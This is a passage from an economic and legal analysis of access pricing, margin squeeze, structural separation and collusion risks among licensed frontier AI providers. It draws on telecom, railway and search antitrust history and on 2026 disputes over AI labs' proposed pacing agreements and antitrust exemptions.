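The economists Robert Willig and William Baumol developed the efficient component pricing rule, which sets the wholesale price at the retail price minus the provider's own downstream cost. With a retail price of $100 and a downstream cost of $30, the wholesale price is $70. The provider spends $20 serving the entrant's customer and keeps $50, the same amount it would have earned by selling the product itself.

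A cost-based rule sets the wholesale price from the provider's costs. If the regulator adds $15 to the $20 serving cost as a fair share of the provider's fixed costs, including depreciation and the allowed return, the wholesale price is $35.

| | Efficient component price | Cost-based price |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $70 | $35 |
| Provider's margin on each wholesale sale | $50 | $15 |
| Lowest retail price for an entrant with a downstream cost of $25 | $95 | $60 |
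| Lowest retail price for an entrant with a downstream cost of $30 | $100 | $65 |
| Lowest retail price for an entrant with a downstream cost of $40 | $110 | $75 |

At an access price of $70, an entrant can undercut the provider only if its own costs are below $30. The efficient component pricing rule thus prevents waste, because customers do not move to a company that uses more resources to do the same job. But if $15 is enough to cover the fixed costs, the other $35 of the provider's margin is cartel rent, and the provider keeps it whether it or the entrant makes the sale.

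At an access price of $35, an entrant as efficient as the provider can sell for $65. An entrant with a downstream cost of $40 can also undercut the $100 product, but only until competition brings the price down to $65. A regulator might accept some temporary waste in return for a price cut of more than a third. But it would need several entrants, because a single one could charge $99 and keep most of the rent.

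The cost-based rule also gives the provider a stronger reason to sabotage its rivals. While the retail price is $100, the provider earns $50 from its own subscriber and $15 from an entrant's, so it loses $35 whenever a customer switches to the entrant. It would lose nothing if the access price were $70. Under the cost-based rule, slowing down the entrant's requests could be very profitable, so a regulator that chooses this rule needs better audits of speed and quality, at least until the retail price has fallen.

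Telecom, New Zealand's former state telephone company, proposed using the efficient component pricing rule to charge a new rival, Clear Communications, for connecting local calls. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, held that Telecom could do so even if the charge included monopoly profit. The judges noted that the government could control Telecom's prices separately if it wanted to remove that profit.

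This suggests a way to combine the two rules. If a regulator first caps the coding product at $65, subtracting the $30 downstream cost gives a wholesale price of $35, the same as under the cost-based rule. The efficient component pricing rule is reasonable when the retail price is already under control, but in a closed group with unregulated retail prices, it passes the cartel's price on to everyone who builds on the models.

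The rule also assumes that each sale by an entrant replaces one by the provider. Suppose only six in ten of the entrant's customers would otherwise have bought the provider's product. The provider then loses an average of $30 in margin on each entrant sale, so the wholesale price should be $50 instead of $70. Mark Armstrong, Chris Doyle and John Vickers worked out this adjustment in 1996. The adjustment matters for AI because many downstream firms, such as the contract-review company before its provider entered the legal market, bring in customers the provider would never have reached.

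### Squeezing the margin

Now suppose the provider raises the wholesale price to $80 and keeps its own product at $100. An entrant has $20 left to cover a downstream cost of $30, so it loses $10 on every subscriber even if it is as efficient as the provider. The provider's coding division would also lose $10 if it had to pay $80. But that payment would only move money within the company, which still earns $50 on each subscriber.

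The provider could produce the same squeeze by leaving the wholesale price at $70 and cutting the price of its own product to $90. It could also do so without changing either price. If a new version of the model uses 25% more tokens for the same work, an entrant's bill rises from $70 to $87.50, while the provider pays no token bill for its own product.

American antitrust law offers entrants little help. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), independent internet providers complained that AT&T squeezed their margins by charging them too much for access to its lines and its own customers too little. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them access and they had not shown that its retail prices were predatory. European law treats a margin squeeze by a dominant firm as an abuse in its own right, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *TeliaSonera* (2011).

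In 2003 the European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million because, for several years, it had charged rivals more for a telephone line than it charged its own retail customers. The German regulator had approved the wholesale charge, but Deutsche Telekom could have raised its retail prices to give rivals a margin. A regulator that watches only the wholesale price can therefore approve a margin squeeze without noticing it.

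An AI regulator could require each provider to pass an imputation test before changing its wholesale or retail price. The regulator would calculate what the tokens used by the provider's own product would cost at the wholesale price, add the product's downstream cost, and check that the retail price covers both. If the tokens cost $80 at the wholesale price and the downstream cost is $30, the retail price would have to be at least $110. The test should use the average subscriber's token use, not the heaviest users'.

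The regulator would also have to decide whose downstream cost to use. If a small entrant needs $38 to do what the provider does for $30, a test based on the provider's cost would not protect it. Using $38 would help the entrant grow, but customers would pay $8 more. That might be worth doing for a year or two if the entrant's costs were likely to fall, but it is hard to justify as a permanent rule.

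### What happened after the Telecommunications Act of 1996

The United States tried cost-based access on a large scale when the 1996 act opened local telephone service to competition. The Bell companies had to lease parts of their networks, called unbundled network elements, to rivals. These included the wire to a customer's home and the switch that directed calls. An entrant that leased a full set could offer telephone service without owning a network.

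The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based the rents on forward-looking cost, meaning what each element would cost in an efficient network built with current technology, keeping only the locations of the Bell companies' existing switching centres. It rejected the efficient component pricing rule because that rule took existing retail prices as given and did nothing to lower them.

The Bell companies fought the rules in court for years. In 1999 the Supreme Court confirmed that the FCC could choose the pricing method, but ruled that the agency had not properly considered which elements entrants needed. In 2002 the Court upheld the FCC's chosen method, forward-looking cost. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's revised lists of elements that year and in 2004, and the FCC then phased out the cheap switching that entrants needed to lease a complete service.

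By then entrants were leasing complete service on about 17 million lines. Two of the largest were the long-distance companies AT&T and MCI. AT&T stopped seeking new household customers in July 2004, and within two years former Bell companies had bought both it and MCI. Several entrants that leased only the wires and added their own broadband equipment had failed earlier. NorthPoint and Rhythms shut down in 2001, after the collapse in technology shares, and Covad survived only by going through bankruptcy.

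In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025) consider the leasing rules an expensive failure. Both worked at the FCC while it applied the rules. They argue that compulsory leasing discouraged the Bell companies and their rivals from investing, and let entrants profit by reselling the Bells' capacity without inventing anything. In their account, real competition came from mobile and cable companies with their own networks. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100% in 1996 to about 25%.

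They are more positive about the simpler rules on connecting calls and letting customers keep their telephone numbers, which left each company to run its own network. Nuechterlein and Shelanski quote Justice Stephen Breyer's view that meaningful competition was likely to emerge in the parts of a business that companies did not share.

Their account of who eventually beat the Bell companies is convincing, but it doesn't show that leasing was useless before then. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that entrants had spent about $55 billion on new facilities between 1996 and 2000, although some of that was part of the investment bubble. The rules also changed so often that the American experience is a poor test of what a stable access duty would do.

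API access would avoid one of the 1996 act's main burdens. The Supreme Court observed in *Trinko* that the Bell companies had to design new systems to lease out elements that existed only deep inside their networks. AI providers already sell access to their models, so a regulator would be changing the terms of an existing market. Compulsory hosting would be closer to the act, because providers would have to adapt their models and security to other companies' machines.

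Setting prices by forward-looking cost would suit AI as badly as Chile's method of basing them on a hypothetical efficient company. If the cost of rebuilding the model fell by 90%, the $15 in the coding example would fall to $1.50 and the wholesale price would fall to $21.50, regardless of what the provider had spent.

### Countries that kept unbundling

Several countries kept compulsory leasing for longer, and its defenders cite their results. In France, the company Free used France Télécom's lines to launch broadband for €29.99 a month in 2002. It soon added television and telephone service, later built its own fibre network, and opened a mobile network in 2012. In Japan, SoftBank used leased lines to sell broadband at roughly half the usual price from 2001, and later became one of the country's main mobile operators.

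In *Next Generation Connectivity* (2010), a review of international experience for the FCC, Yochai Benkler and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Center concluded that open-access rules had played a central part in the spread of broadband in most of the best-performing countries. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret, however, because Japan and France also differ from the United States in population density, public investment and how many homes could get cable.

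Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015) avoided much of this problem in *Unbundling the Incumbent* by comparing local areas within the United Kingdom. They found that entry through leased lines increased broadband subscriptions only in the early years, but kept improving service quality. Competition from cable, which had its own network, increased both subscriptions and quality. So access can improve products even where it doesn't bring in more customers, but competition from a second network is more effective.

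*Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller, 2012) examines how access regulation affected investment by more than 70 fixed-line telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years. It relates each company's network investment to an index of how strictly its country regulated access, and allows for investment and regulation influencing each other. It estimates that stricter access rules reduced investment by individual companies, including entrants, and by the industry as a whole.

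They also found that regulators gave entrants more access where the established company had invested more. Companies that expect this will invest less. An AI provider would have the same worry if it spent $20 billion on a model and the regulator could then cut the wholesale price. The regulator could reduce that risk by fixing the pricing formula before training begins and keeping it for as long as the provider sells the model.

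The study measures investment, not benefit to customers, and some of the investment that was not made would have duplicated existing wires. The results are still a serious warning for a regulator that wants entrants to lease access first and build their own networks later.

### When entrants may not build their own model

European regulators often justified access duties with the "ladder of investment" theory, associated with the economist Martin Cave. An entrant would begin by reselling service, then lease lines and add its own equipment, and finally build a network. The regulator would gradually make the lower steps less attractive to keep the entrant climbing. The French operator Free is the best example of an entrant that climbed most of the way.

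If safety licensing bars entrants from training frontier models, cheap access cannot discourage them from doing so, which largely removes one of the main objections to access duties. However, the licensed providers may still spend less on new models and data centres if they have to share the benefits.

But the licence also removes the kind of competition that Nuechterlein and Shelanski credit with defeating the Bell companies. Cable and mobile companies did not need the Bells' permission to compete with them, and Congress had removed legal barriers to entry. The United States dealt with weak access rules by waiting for new technology, but that wait could be indefinite if the group of AI providers is closed.

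While entry remains closed, the regulator should not raise wholesale prices or reduce access over time to push downstream firms to develop their own frontier models. A firm that lost access could not replace it with its own model, because it could not get a licence.

Entrants could still invest in everything below the licensing threshold. A coding company might train a small model that handles 80% of its users' requests and buy frontier access only for the rest. If all requests cost about the same, that would cut its wholesale bill from $35 to $7, plus the cost of its own model. Regulators should forbid minimum purchases that would prevent this, unless the customer has accepted one in return for a genuine saving.

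The duty would matter less if the licensed providers competed hard. Three providers with separate models resemble a telephone company, a cable company and a mobile network more than a single Bell company. An entrant could buy from whichever offered the best terms, and wholesale prices might fall without a regulator's order. If the three coordinated, or if each had its own coding product and preferred to keep rivals out, access would depend on the regulator.

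### Google's duty to supply rival search engines

The closest recent American example is *United States v. Google*. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to help its competitors. His *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), signed that December, sets out two forms of access.

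First, Google must give qualified competitors parts of its search index and the user-behaviour data it uses in certain ranking systems. It may charge only the marginal (extra) cost of supplying them. It does not have to hand over its algorithms or trained language models. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* explains, the user data shows what people click on and how long they hover over a link, which helps a search engine improve its results.

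The second is syndication, in which Google supplies search results for a competitor to show its own users. Competitors get a five-year licence, on financial terms no worse than those Google offers anyone else. FindLaw describes these terms as market rates. A monopolist's market rate may include monopoly profit, as the $70 price does in the coding example. So the judgment could help rivals build better search engines while doing little to reduce what Google earns from supplying them.

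Google's competitors may use syndicated results for at most 40% of their American queries in the first year, and this cap then falls over five years. They must also show that they plan to invest and compete. The aim is to make them independent of Google, as regulators hoped leased lines would do for telephone entrants. Copying the falling cap into a frontier AI licence would be a mistake, because it would cut entrants off from a model that the law forbids them to replace with their own.

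Google also doesn't have to answer queries that software generates, only those from human users. This protects it from companies that might copy its results in bulk. A similar exclusion for AI would make API access nearly worthless, because a coding tool may send a model dozens of automated requests to complete one task for one person. A licence would have to distinguish those requests from bulk copying in some other way.

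The judgment provides for a committee of five technical experts, funded by Google, that can inspect the company's source code and investigate complaints. The court did not appoint the first three members until January 2026, according to a Department of Justice (2026) status report. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that in late July the two sides were still negotiating where the committee's staff could work after leaving and whether courts could make them testify. In August they had yet to agree on how Google would cover the staff's legal risks.

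Google appealed in January and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing requirements. The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports that Google objected to helping AI companies such as OpenAI and argued that it could not recover its trade secrets once it had shared them, even if it won the appeal. Mehta refused in May because the sharing was still months away. According to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*, he said the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of qualified competitors were "far from established".

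The government has also appealed, and in July it told the appeals court that Google should not be able to keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. A year after the final judgment, the access duties have led to more procedural argument than evidence about competition.

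The European Union has ordered something similar under the Digital Markets Act. Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get five years' access to Google's search data at cost-based prices (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries from EU rivals*). Recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models (PPC Land, *Brussels forces Google to hand rivals its search data*). Google appealed in September 2026, and licensing is due to start in January 2027.

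The search company DuckDuckGo has found a weakness in this arrangement. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports that competitors must pass external audits before they get the data, while Google's costs, which it uses to set the price, need no external audit. An AI provider could raise its wholesale price from $35 to $50 just by assigning more of its fixed costs to wholesale customers, so an access rule should require independent audits of both the provider and those customers.

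### Separating the models from the products

Structural separation would avoid much of this supervision, because a provider with no coding tool has no reason to slow down another firm's tool or squeeze that firm's margin. American antitrust enforcers chose this approach in 1984, when they made AT&T give up its local telephone companies after it obstructed MCI and other rivals.

Courts have recently been reluctant to do the same to technology companies. The Justice Department and 17 states asked a Virginia court to make Google sell its advertising exchange and the software that publishers use to manage advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused in September 2026 and ordered Google to change its conduct instead (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). The changes include closer integration between Google's products and those of its rivals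 (Department of Justice, 2026). American agencies have now failed in all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

A licensing authority could require separation more easily, by making it a condition of the first licence without proving a past violation. Providers would have time to sell or spin off their products before the rule took effect. Waiting would make separation more disruptive, because the models and products would become harder to separate.

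Separation does not remove cartel rent. Suppose the provider in the coding example has 50,000 subscribers at $100, its most profitable price, and loses 1,000 for every $1 it adds. If the law makes it leave the coding business and several companies with downstream costs of $30 take its place, its most profitable wholesale price is $70. Competition among those companies brings the retail price down to $100, the same as before.

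Customers do worse if only one coding company takes the provider's place, because that company adds its own mark-up to the $70 wholesale price. It charges $125, and the number of subscribers falls to 25,000. Economists call this double marginalisation. An integrated provider avoids it by considering the profit from the model and the product together. Separation therefore works best with a wholesale price limit and several downstream competitors. At a wholesale price of $35, they would charge $65 and serve 85,000 subscribers.

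The boundary between a model and a product is also harder to draw than the one between a railway and a coal mine. A provider could train its model to plan a project, write the code and test it, leaving little for a separate coding tool to do. A regulator would have to decide whether the provider had improved its model or entered a forbidden business. After the AT&T break-up, Judge Harold Greene spent more than a decade ruling on requests from the regional telephone companies to enter businesses the settlement had closed to them. Narechania and Sitaraman are right that ownership is easy to check, but someone still has to define which businesses a provider may not own.

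Britain tried a less drastic version in 2005, when British Telecom agreed to run its local network as a separate division, Openreach. Openreach had to serve BT's retail business and BT's rivals through the same systems and at the same prices. The number of unbundled lines rose from about 200,000 at the end of 2005 to more than five million three years later, though lower regulated charges for the lines also contributed to the increase.

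The equivalent for AI would be to put each provider's products in a separate division that buys model use through the public API, with the same prices, queues and release dates as outside customers. A margin squeeze would then appear as a loss in the division's accounts, and its managers' pay could depend on the division's results instead of the whole company's. The company's shareholders would still gain from favouring the division, so audits would still be needed. The licence could let the authority order a full sale of the division if auditors found repeated favouritism, which would give the provider a reason to make the internal separation work.

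## Preventing the rules from helping the providers collude

When a provider charges its own products the public price for model use, it finds it harder to favour them, but its rivals also learn exactly what it charges. This is harmless when the regulated company is a local electricity monopoly, which has nobody to collude with. Among three or four AI providers, however, rules on published prices, equal treatment and maximum prices could help the companies coordinate their prices as a cartel would.

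### What a cartel needs

A cartel has to agree on terms, notice when a member cheats, punish the cheat and keep outsiders from taking its customers. Railways carrying freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast tried to do all four from 1879, when no federal law forbade it. Their Joint Executive Committee gave each railway a share of the eastbound traffic and circulated weekly figures on what each had carried. When cooperation broke down, rates fell sharply for weeks at a time before the railways returned to the agreement. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) found several such price wars in 328 weeks of grain rates from 1880 to 1886. The committee could not keep new railways out, so it gave them shares too.

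A closed licence would keep out newcomers, but colluding providers would still find it hard to detect each other's secret discounts. A provider that loses business may not know whether a rival undercut it or its customers needed fewer tokens.

In the cartel example used earlier, each of the three providers earns 533 a year before fixed costs. One that secretly sold more than its share could earn 711 until the others noticed. If all three then competed for good, it would earn 400. Cheating therefore gains 178 a year at first and costs 133 a year afterwards. If *v* is the value today of a dollar received in a year, and *T* is the number of years before the others notice, cheating pays when

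*v*^*T* < 178/(178 + 133) ≈ 0.57

At an interest rate of 10%, *v* is 0.91, and cheating pays only if it stays hidden for almost six years. But suppose the providers see an even chance each year that a new kind of model will disrupt the market and end the cartel. Then *v* falls to 0.45, and cheating pays if it stays hidden for nine months. Keeping contracts secret for a year could therefore undermine a cartel in a fast-changing industry, but it would do little once licensing had slowed the industry down.

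### When publishing prices raises them

In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Suppliers had been giving many customers confidential discounts, and the authority hoped that publication would make them compete harder. Instead, average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard (1997) found little support for an economic upturn or a capacity shortage as the explanation, and concluded that publication had helped the suppliers to compete less. A before-and-after study of one product cannot rule out every other cause, but general inflation, at about 2%, explains little of the rise.

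American railways provide a similar case. In 1986 Congress made them disclose more about their contracts with grain shippers, and Stephen Fuller, Fred Ruppel and David Bessler (1990) found that rates for grain from the Plains rose afterwards.

Publication has also lowered prices. Israel made supermarket chains post the price of every item online in 2015, and Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi (2023) found that prices fell by 4–5% relative to several control groups. In Chile, by contrast, Fernando Luco (2019) found that a government website listing petrol prices raised stations' margins by about 9% on average, and by less where drivers used it more. Publication seems to help customers when they learn something new from it and act on it. A builder who already asks several suppliers for quotes learns little from a published price, while each supplier learns what discounts its rivals give.

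Large AI customers are more like the builder, because they negotiate with several providers and their contracts are worth enough for a rival to study closely. Small customers mostly pay list prices, which providers already publish, so a regulator can require public list prices with little risk. But the neutrality statute also requires providers to post their discounts, which could repeat the Danish mistake.

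### Discounts that spread to everyone

Suppose a provider sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $9 per million, and each million costs $4 to serve. A new customer offers to buy 10 trillion at $7. The provider would make $30 million on the sale. If the law entitled every existing customer to the same price, the provider would also lose $200 million on its existing sales, so it would refuse the offer.

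Thomas Cooper (1986) analysed a version of this rule in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion*. In his model, two sellers compete over two periods, and either can promise first-period customers a refund of the difference if it cuts its price in the second. The promise makes a later cut expensive, so the rival, which can see the promise, has less to fear from raising its own price. Cooper shows that at least one seller will choose to make the promise and that both then charge more, without communicating.

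In 1963, General Electric promised buyers of its large power-station turbines that any discount would also apply to orders from the previous six months. It published a simplified price book, sold at a uniform percentage of the book price, and hired accountants to confirm that it kept this promise. Westinghouse, its main rival, adopted the same system within a year. Their prices stayed almost identical for about a decade, until the Justice Department made them abandon the system.

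A law can have the same effect. From 1991, American drug companies had to give Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, a rebate based partly on the lowest price they charged anyone else. Fiona Scott Morton (1997) found that prices of branded drugs with generic competitors rose by about 4% on average. However, Keith Crocker and Thomas Lyon (1994) concluded that equal-price clauses in natural gas contracts mainly kept long-term prices in line with the market.

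A regulator could avoid much of the danger of collusion by applying the strictest equal-treatment rule only to the terms a provider gives its own products and affiliates. If the provider gave its own coding tool a discount, it would have to give every competing tool the same discount. A discount for an independent hospital group would not automatically extend to other customers, so the provider could still use it to win business from a rival. However, outside customers would have only the looser protection against unexplained differences in the terms they get.

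### A ceiling as a target

Many American states capped credit-card interest rates in the 1980s, most often at 18%, and many banks charged exactly the maximum. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) examines why. A bank with high costs might have wanted to charge more, in which case the cap was working as intended. A bank that would otherwise have charged less was probably using 18% as a target that its rivals could also see. Knittel and Stango used differences in banks' costs and markets to separate the two cases. They found that this tacit collusion was common in the early 1980s but harder to sustain by the end of the decade, when the card market had become national.

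Greek fruit and vegetable sellers may have used legal limits on their mark-ups to coordinate prices. Christos Genakos, Pantelis Koutroumpis and Mario Pagliero (2018) found that after Greece abolished its limits on wholesale and retail mark-ups, prices fell relative to those of products the limits had never covered.

The evidence that price ceilings help firms collude is mixed. Lawrence Ausubel argued in 1991 that credit card interest rates stayed high partly because many customers do not expect to borrow and so ignore the rate. Dirk Engelmann and Wieland Müller (2011) designed a laboratory market to encourage collusion at a price ceiling and still found no clear sign of it.

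Suppose competition would bring the price of a million tokens to $6, and the regulator sets a ceiling of $8.20. If the ceiling helps the providers settle on $8.20, customers pay $2.20 more. But if the providers would have colluded at $12 anyway, the ceiling saves customers $3.80. This is another reason to hold off on a common ceiling while providers are still undercutting one another. A rule against raising the price of an existing model is safer in this respect, because it gives the providers no common price to settle on.

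### When the regulator protects the group

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate American railways and banned the traffic-sharing agreements their cartel had relied on. It also made railways publish their rates, forbade secret rebates, and generally stopped them from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. A railway that cut its Chicago–New York rate might therefore have to cut rates at the stations in between. From 1889 it had to give three days' notice of a reduction, which gave rivals time to match it.

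Economists and historians still disagree about who gained from railway regulation. Paul MacAvoy (1965) compared official and actual grain rates and found that railways kept to the official rates more closely after 1887, until court decisions in the 1890s weakened the commission. Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast (1989) used railway share prices and votes in Congress to conclude that the railways and short-distance shippers gained at the expense of long-distance shippers. Thomas Ulen argued that the cartel had policed itself fairly well before 1887, so it needed the commission's help less. Albro Martin, in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), blamed the commission for depriving the railways of investment by refusing rate increases after Congress strengthened its powers in 1906.

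These findings are compatible. The railways did well when the early commission could enforce published and equal rates but had little power to lower them, and they did worse once it could set maximum rates. An AI regulator that can enforce only a neutrality rule might likewise help the providers more than their customers.

The commission later protected trucking companies from competition too. Congress put trucking under the commission's control in 1935, and a new carrier then had to show that the public needed its service, usually over the objections of existing carriers. In 1948 Congress exempted groups of carriers from antitrust law when they set rates together with the commission's approval. Carriers paid large sums for one another's operating permits. When Congress opened the industry to new carriers in 1980, they had to write off what they had paid, because the permits no longer kept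 competitors out.

Capture can be reversed. The commission had begun to admit more truckers in the late 1970s, and the airline regulator, which had approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years, loosened its rules at about the same time. But officials could do this because an extra trucking company or airline posed no great danger. An AI licensing authority could always refuse a newcomer on safety grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell when those grounds were genuine.

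### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

AI companies have proposed coordinating on the pace of development, though not on price. In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

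Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the essay also called for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

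On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim the agreement reduced the value of subscriptions, but do not object to the companies asking government for regulation. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

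The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The companies' public statements are on record, but the claims that they agreed to slow anything, and that any subscriber got a worse product as a result, are still allegations.

Trump administration officials were hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both an exemption and new regulations, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would protect incumbents from challengers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, not the narrow one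 in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies asked for the exemption in order to keep rivals out, which no agency has shown.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced an antitrust exemption bill in July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to the *Buist* complaint, Congress had not enacted any exemption by mid-September.

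Two months later, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted agency guidance. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law allows more safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who advised on the bill, counters that guidance would not stop private lawsuits and that agency reviews often take months. It quotes testimony that antitrust concerns had kept members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, from even discussing how to counter distillation.

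### From pace to price and access

Competitors have used safety to justify restricting price competition before. An American engineers' association forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). One of the Chamber's experts worries that, even without an exemption, agencies and courts applying existing law to a safety slowdown might weigh its benefits against the harm to competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The expert would prefer guidance from the agencies.

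The Senate bill would protect companies that exchange information about listed security risks, such as help with biological weapons, or that agree to delay or limit a model's release, development or use. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. According to a press release published by Capitol Releases, the bill would preserve the existing protections against price-fixing and monopolisation.

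That description is only partly right, because the clause that rules out price-fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of price information applies to information sharing and does not mention agreements to delay or to limit use. An agreement on price would probably still be illegal, because it is neither a delay nor a limit on use. But an agreement to limit use can raise the price without anyone discussing it. If three providers in the earlier example cut their total sales from 60 units to 40 for security reasons, the price rises from 40 to 60, just as it would under a cartel.

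Collusion could also restrict access. Just Security suggests that companies might jointly limit a new model to trusted partners for a time, so that foreign developers could not copy its abilities from whichever company released it first. This could be a sensible precaution, but if the providers drew up a common list of trusted partners, they might leave off a coding company that competed with all of them.

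The bill requires the companies to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, but it sets no waiting period and no expiry date. The department must keep the notice from the public and may use it only for enforcement under the act, so a separate price regulator could not see it. Once the companies had met their burden of proof, the department could obtain an injunction only by showing that the agreement was likely to increase security risks overall, and higher prices would not be enough. A Just Security article calls abuse "highly unlikely" under these safeguards, but they protect price and access less than the article suggests.

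The drafters could extend the ban on price-fixing and boycotts to joint delays, make each agreement lapse after a few months, and have a government body choose the trusted customers. It would be better for the government to set the pace itself. If an agency limits training runs and each provider obeys separately, the providers need no agreement with one another. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation on pacing. Even then, the agency should ask who gains from the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and a slower race can preserve market shares, as the railways' committee tried to do.

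### Who should see what

A customer who suspects discrimination wants to see what others pay. But if the regulator publishes those customers' contracts, the providers can also see which of their rivals have been giving discounts. The regulator therefore has to decide, for each kind of information, who needs it and how soon.

| Information | Who sees it immediately | What the public sees later |
|---|---|---|
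| List prices and rules for refusing customers | Everyone | The same |
| Individual contracts and discounts | The regulator | Whether it found unjustified differences |
| Audits of speed and refusals | The regulator and the affected customer | Results for each provider |
| Costs and planned capacity | The regulator | Total costs of a generation of models, after its sales end |
| Agreements to delay a release | The safety and competition authorities | The reason and the duration, once disclosure is safe |

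The history of ocean shipping suggests that confidential filing can make collusion harder. American law long let shipping lines set rates together in groups called conferences. From 1984 the lines had to publish the main terms of their contracts and offer them to similar customers. A 1998 law let them file the rates confidentially with a regulator and removed the duty to offer the same terms to others. The main conference for cargo from Asia to the United States closed within about a year of the change. Confidentiality was only part of the cause, because the law also stopped conferences from barring their members from signing separate contracts. Some lines kept discussing voluntary rate guidelines afterward.

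Publishing only average prices does less to prevent collusion when the group is this small. If three providers with equal sales have an average price of $7, the one charging $9 can work out that the other two average $6. American antitrust agencies once told hospitals that they could safely share price statistics if the data were more than three months old, came from at least five hospitals, and no hospital counted for more than a quarter of any statistic. Three AI providers could not have met those conditions, and the agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023.

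Using separate staff for safety talks would help keep commercially useful information from the people who set prices. Engineers don't set prices, but if they told the sales department that a rival had postponed its next model, the department could use the news to avoid offering discounts. Merging companies already use small "clean teams" to study each other's confidential data without telling their sales staff. But this separation would not cover an AI provider's chief executive, who may decide both the release date and the price. The talks should therefore be limited to hazards and test results, with a government lawyer present, and providers should give release dates only to the authority.

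None of these measures lets new providers into the market, so the authority should also review the number of licences on a fixed schedule. New York limited its taxi licences in 1937 and did not increase the number until 1996. By 2014 a licence had sold for more than $1 million, and owners who had paid such prices had a strong reason to oppose new ones. An AI authority could commit to reviewing the number every two years and to publishing its reasons if it refused a qualified applicant. The competition authority should give its own opinion, since the safety authority would take the blame for an accident but not for high prices.

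Confidential filing makes regulatory capture harder to notice, because the public cannot see whether the regulator is examining the contracts it receives. In trade-secret cases, courts often let a party's lawyers and experts read documents that the party itself may not. A regulator could give a customer's outside auditor the same right. The auditor could check whether a competing tool had an unjustified discount and report back without revealing the price. Small customers could not afford an auditor, so the regulator would have to pay for one from licence fees.

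## Keeping safety controls under a duty to serve and a price limit

An outside auditor can judge a discount from a contract and some cost figures, but a refusal on safety grounds is harder to judge because the evidence may be secret and few people can interpret it. A provider may need to turn away some customers, limit what others do with a model, or delay a release for safety reasons, but a provider that only wants to hold back a rival can also cite safety. The duty to serve will have little effect if a regulator accepts every such claim, but if the regulator demands proof before any refusal, a customer could do serious harm while the dispute continues.

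### Restricted access in 2026

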